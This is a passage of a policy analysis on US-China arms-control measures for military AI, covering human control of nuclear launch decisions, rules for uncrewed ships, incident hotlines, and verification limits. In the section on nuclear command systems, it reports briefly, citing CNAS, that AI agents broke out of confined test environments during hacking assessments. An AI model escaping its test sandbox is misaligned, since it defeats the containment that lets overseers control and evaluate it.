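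Russia is the most likely to object, since it opposed similar wording at the 2026 treaty conference. But Su and colleagues note that Sergei Karakaev, who commands its missile forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". Russia could therefore probably accept the short Lima sentence without changing how its forces work. A list of definitions would give it much more to object to. The other four could ask for the sentence first and negotiate definitions separately, although some experts call a pledge without benchmarks "little more than an illusion of safety".

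Su and colleagues also propose an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They believe no such system is in operation yet. The ban might have to cover vehicles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a government could otherwise avoid it by calling a drone conventional. Russia's Poseidon underwater drone would probably fall under the ban, which gives Russia a reason to refuse.

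### Rules for ships and aircraft without crews

In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, then collided with it, and the drone crashed. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, the Russian pilot's actions would have broken the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

Tom Shugart proposes closing such gaps in three stages in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024):

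1. The United States and allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines announce how their own uncrewed ships and aircraft will behave.
2. Washington and Beijing make small changes to their existing maritime agreements, which either can suspend.
3. They negotiate fuller rules. Crewed ships get radio frequencies for reaching uncrewed ones, neither side blinds the other's navigation or collision sensors, and neither puts nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.

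Under the fuller rules, either government could exempt its drones at any time from every rule except the nuclear one. Shugart expects governments might set the rules aside in a serious crisis. A government may then want to send a drone close to an enemy ship, because losing a drone is less serious than losing a crew. The rules are meant to keep an accident in ordinary times from starting a crisis.

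A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute argues that Washington and Beijing hardly need another accord, because their existing ones already contain the mechanisms that made the 1972 agreement work. Shugart also prefers to amend the existing agreements. A harder objection to answer is that Chinese warships have risked collisions with American ones despite those agreements. In Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, Shugart replies that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China does not. This would make American drones more predictable to a Chinese captain, though it would not deter one who meant to ram them.

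Imperfect rules can still limit harm. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other on their shared border in 2020, despite agreements to restrict weapons there. Shugart notes that they fought with fists and clubs, not firearms, and that the agreements may have prevented more deaths.

Su and colleagues propose extending the discussion to submarines, which countries rely on to retaliate after a first strike. In December 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States tested AI on sonar data as a way to track Chinese submarines. Rules of safe conduct could reduce dangerous encounters underwater, but navies would be reluctant to reveal where their submarines are.

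### What an AI warning should contain

The agreed incident channel still has no public definition of an incident. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body modelled on the U.S. and Chinese militaries' maritime talks. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The body's subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives.

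Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, would give the channel a narrower task. Officials would first try to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, whether it is spreading and whether someone has faked it. They would leave blame for later. A message would include:

- the period when the incident happened
- the sector it affected
- how confident the sender is about who caused it
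- any signs of deception
- what the sender has done to contain it

Someone could also fake the warning itself. In a reply published with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, suggests that both governments promise not to use AI to simulate or manipulate official communications, and that they agree on ways to verify voice and text messages. His other suggestions include a shared classification of failures and incidents, so that both sides mean the same thing by "accidental disruption".

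Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake it for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University questions the value of the existing military hotline, given China's silence during the balloon incident. AsiaOne quotes her warning that Beijing may take days to decide how to respond. That is a strong objection to relying on conversations, but a short factual form like Qi's would need less discussion. Beijing could therefore authorise duty officers to send it without waiting for a political decision, though it is unclear whether it would.

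### A collision at night

Suppose an uncrewed American patrol vessel hits a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea at two in the morning. Stokes and Remler cited a collision involving an autonomous drone ship in May 2026 as a case the two countries need to discuss. The table combines ideas from Shugart, Qi, and Godek and Elmgren, and its deadlines are illustrative.

| Time after the collision | Who contacts whom | What they disclose |
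|---|---|---|
| Within 5 minutes | The vessel's American operators radio the frigate | The vessel has no crew; whether it is armed; whether they can still control it |
| Within 15 minutes | The American fleet headquarters calls its Chinese counterpart | Time and place; whether anyone ordered the manoeuvre, if known; what other American drones nearby are doing |
| Within 1 hour | The Chinese headquarters replies | Injuries and damage; whether it needs help; what the frigate will do next |
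| Within 6 hours | American officials send a notice through the AI incident channel if they suspect the software | Signs of a fault or interference; whether other vessels use the same software; steps taken to contain the problem |
| Within 30 days | Both navies hold a special review | Courses, lights, radio calls and changes to procedures |

The first call is the most urgent, because the frigate's captain has to decide whether other drones nearby are about to attack. The operators may not know why the vessel hit the frigate, but they can say that it is unarmed and has stopped. The Chinese crew can see whether it has stopped and, if any weapons would be visible, whether it is unarmed.

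The American headquarters should not claim more than it knows. After 15 minutes, it may be unable to tell whether the software failed, someone jammed the navigation signal or the frigate turned across the vessel's path. If Washington called the collision an accident and later found that an operator had been steering, Beijing would have less reason to believe its next message. Jiang's proposed hotline would let a government say that an incident is still under investigation, which is more useful than giving a confident explanation that turns out to be wrong.

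Neither side would disclose its software, the full performance of its sensors or its rules for opening fire. The Americans could release the vessel's course, because the frigate's radar would have recorded much of it anyway. The recordings would also help reviewers establish whether either vessel broke the rules, even if nobody could identify the software fault.

The wreck might cause a second dispute. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines, and China returned it five days later. An agreement could require the return of lost drones. But according to CNAS, others cannot verify in advance how a government would react if its drone were seized or destroyed.

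If a Chinese drone hit an American destroyer, officers in a Chinese operations room would have to make the first call within minutes. Freeman's account suggests that they might wait for instructions instead. The two navies could settle this in advance through their maritime working group. The group met in Hawaii in late May 2026 and assessed how well both sides were following the existing rules for encounters (Jiang, 2026, *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication*, China Daily).

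### A promise not to attack nuclear command systems

A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network may have only minutes to decide whether its rival is attacking. Three recent proposals deal with this danger, but they would forbid different things.

- **Sisson** would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. A general could still order one.
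- **Jiang** would ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.
- **Kahl** would have both countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, even on a human's orders. Hackers working without AI would not break this promise.

A ban on interference by any means would close the gap in Kahl's version. It would also address a weakness in Sisson's version, since software may go further than the person who started it intended. According to CNAS, four leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in the summer of 2026 that agents had broken out of confined test environments during assessments of the agents' hacking skills.

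Any of these promises would be difficult to keep in a war because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. Sun, also replying to Sisson, points out that many missiles, bombers and satellite channels serve both. American commanders fighting over Taiwan would want to disrupt the network that directs China's conventional missiles, and doing so might also cut nuclear communications. Sun thinks technically separating nuclear and conventional systems may be impractical, and would rely more on crisis channels that can help distinguish a real system failure from a hostile act.

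A promise would be easier to keep in peacetime. Neither government has much to gain from making the other less able to recognise a false alarm. But the promise would not rule out spying unless the text defined interference to include it, which intelligence agencies on both sides would probably resist.

### Safety reviews at home

Each state could also examine its own nuclear systems and share its findings in general terms. The United States conducted such a "fail-safe" review in 2022. Su and colleagues suggest that future reviews consider failures in AI models and threats to information security. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) recommends including AI in reviews of the American arsenal and developing criteria for when humans must stay in the loop.

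According to CNAS, the danger of a use of AI depends partly on which tasks people still do and whether the AI has become a single point of failure. A review team could test both by switching off the software that merges warning data and checking whether the crew could still assess an attack. If the crew could not, the military would need a backup before relying on that software.

Governments could share many of the lessons without revealing where their systems are weak. One such lesson, from the 1979 false alarm, is that crews should keep simulated attack data off live warning screens. Su and colleagues see a precedent in past cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a nuclear weapon without the right code.

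A government could announce a review and ignore the findings, and others might never know. But a state that carries out an honest review becomes safer even if its rivals do nothing, so this proposal depends less on trust than a promise not to hack does.

### Exchanges on testing

Kahl suggests that the two militaries exchange their principles for testing AI and document their processes, "not code". This would cover AI used in intelligence, command systems and weapons. They would also notify each other of exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems, and report afterwards on the safety lessons. Qi also sees room for limited sharing of testing practices.

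In such an exchange, an American officer might explain that a patrol drone must complete a set number of night trials, some with its navigation signal jammed, before the navy uses it. A Chinese officer could describe the equivalent requirement. The talks would reduce the risk that one side deploys unreliable equipment, and help the other side recognise a malfunction. The Americans could begin with a directive the Pentagon already publishes, which requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

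Detailed results would be much more sensitive. If the navy admitted that fog confused its drone's cameras, an opponent could wait for fog. Sharing good test methods could also help a rival build better weapons. Critics of talks with China already fear that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China. Stokes and Remler answer that the American military has an established AI policy, so American diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without limiting what their forces can do. The two sides could reasonably share methods and keep their results secret, though this would not prove that either side follows its methods.

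### Shared warning data

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list better confidence in warnings as one benefit that commercial technology could bring to nuclear security. Sun suggests combining data from different sources and developing "joint situational awareness frameworks", which could help leaders judge whether a system failure or activation has a nuclear purpose.

A more detailed model is the unbuilt American-Russian centre in Moscow, where officers were to compare missile data. If American software classified a Chinese space rocket as a missile, a Chinese report on the rocket's direction and expected path could prompt the Americans to recheck. The report would be most useful if analysts received it separately from the software's output, because merging it into the same AI system would remove an independent check.

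Like the Moscow centre, such an exchange would help most with a single puzzling launch on an ordinary day. It would help less during an attack, because the attacker could send false data. Advance launch notices would reveal less about each side's sensors and would be easier to start with.

### What the other side could check

Kahl says that software with military uses, such as a hacking tool, may be on both civilian and military networks, and that outsiders can hardly tell which military drones and satellites use AI. A drone that steers itself, for example, can look exactly like one with a remote pilot. The openness needed to find out which systems use AI could expose a country to espionage.

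Access to the program would not settle the question. The behaviour of a machine-learning system depends on a huge set of numbers produced during training, and an inspector cannot reliably predict what the system will do in a crisis by reading them. The inspector would have to test the system, and a realistic test would show a rival how to fool it. As with a missile's target settings, the owner could also change the program after the inspector left. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, could show that the installed program was the one the inspector had tested, but it could not rule out a second program on another computer.

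Governments could still provide evidence about the people and procedures around the software.

| What a government could show | What others would learn | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, such as a checklist naming who must approve a warning | Which decisions officially belong to people | Whether crews follow the checklist in a crisis |
| Exercises in which a crew handles a false alarm | Whether officers practise questioning the software | Whether the same software and rules apply in wartime |
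| Doctrine and training manuals | What officers learn about the limits of AI | Whether secret orders say something else |
| Staffing, including how many people are on each shift | Whether there are enough people to check the machine | Whether they have the time and confidence to overrule it |

Exercises would probably be the most informative. Sun argues that governments must be able to demonstrate human control, because people nominally in the loop often have little chance to intervene. Foreign observers could watch a crew receive a false attack warning and see whether anyone checked it against other sensors. If the crew accepted ten false warnings, observers would have good reason to doubt the pledge. Rejecting all ten would be weaker evidence that the host was keeping its pledge, since the host would choose the crew and could rehearse the drill.

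Governments would have to keep much secret, including their code, the sensor readings that trigger an alarm, their target lists and any access their hackers already have to foreign networks. No government could prove that it had no such access.

Behaviour at sea is easier to check. CNAS says others can observe a vessel's position, speed, markings, lights and radio broadcasts, and sometimes its weapons. They cannot easily tell whether a human is steering it, which rules it follows when attacked or whether it carries a nuclear weapon. Shugart's proposed ban on putting nuclear weapons on drones would therefore be one of the hardest parts of his proposal to verify.

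Shugart writes that China also tends to see verification as an advantage for the stronger side, partly because some Chinese experts believe the United States misused inspections against the Soviet Union. China generally wants trust before verification, while Western governments tend to use verification to build trust. An early American demand for inspections could therefore end the talks. A more realistic start would be steps that help a country even if the other side cheats, such as safety reviews and clear signals on its own drones.

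### Who should hold the talks

Leaders would have to approve a human-control statement, and Xi would probably have to approve any rule allowing Chinese officers to contact foreign forces without waiting for instructions. The leaders cannot negotiate the technical details themselves. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that their endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless the two governments have agencies able to evaluate AI models, define thresholds and authorise further action.

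Navies are best placed to negotiate rules for uncrewed vessels, because they know how captains behave and already meet to discuss encounters. Stokes and Remler also propose that working-level experts decide what human control means in nuclear operations. Sun advises against rushing into substantive military talks. Beijing has repeatedly suspended military contacts during political disputes, so a separate civilian channel for AI incidents could be useful even if the armed forces had their own.

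China's foreign ministry has one department that deals with AI, nuclear weapons and missiles. The United States spreads AI security policy across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other bodies, AsiaOne reports. The trade negotiators who have led much of the recent AI dialogue can reach their leaders quickly, but they would need help from military specialists to discuss warning systems.

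A statement by all five recognised nuclear powers would need a larger forum. The five powers' own meetings include Russia but exclude India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Su and colleagues think small bilateral and multilateral talks are the most promising for now, and suggest that an AI hotline could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan. According to the South China Morning Post, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute said in Beijing that a global convention on military AI looks unrealistic in the current political climate.

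Experts in unofficial talks can try out ideas without committing their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues. The participants cannot negotiate for their governments or share classified systems, but they can work on definitions that officials might later use. The American and Chinese teams compiled separate glossaries, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. In October 2025 they still had not agreed on a joint version, and the American terms did not include "meaningful human control", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025).
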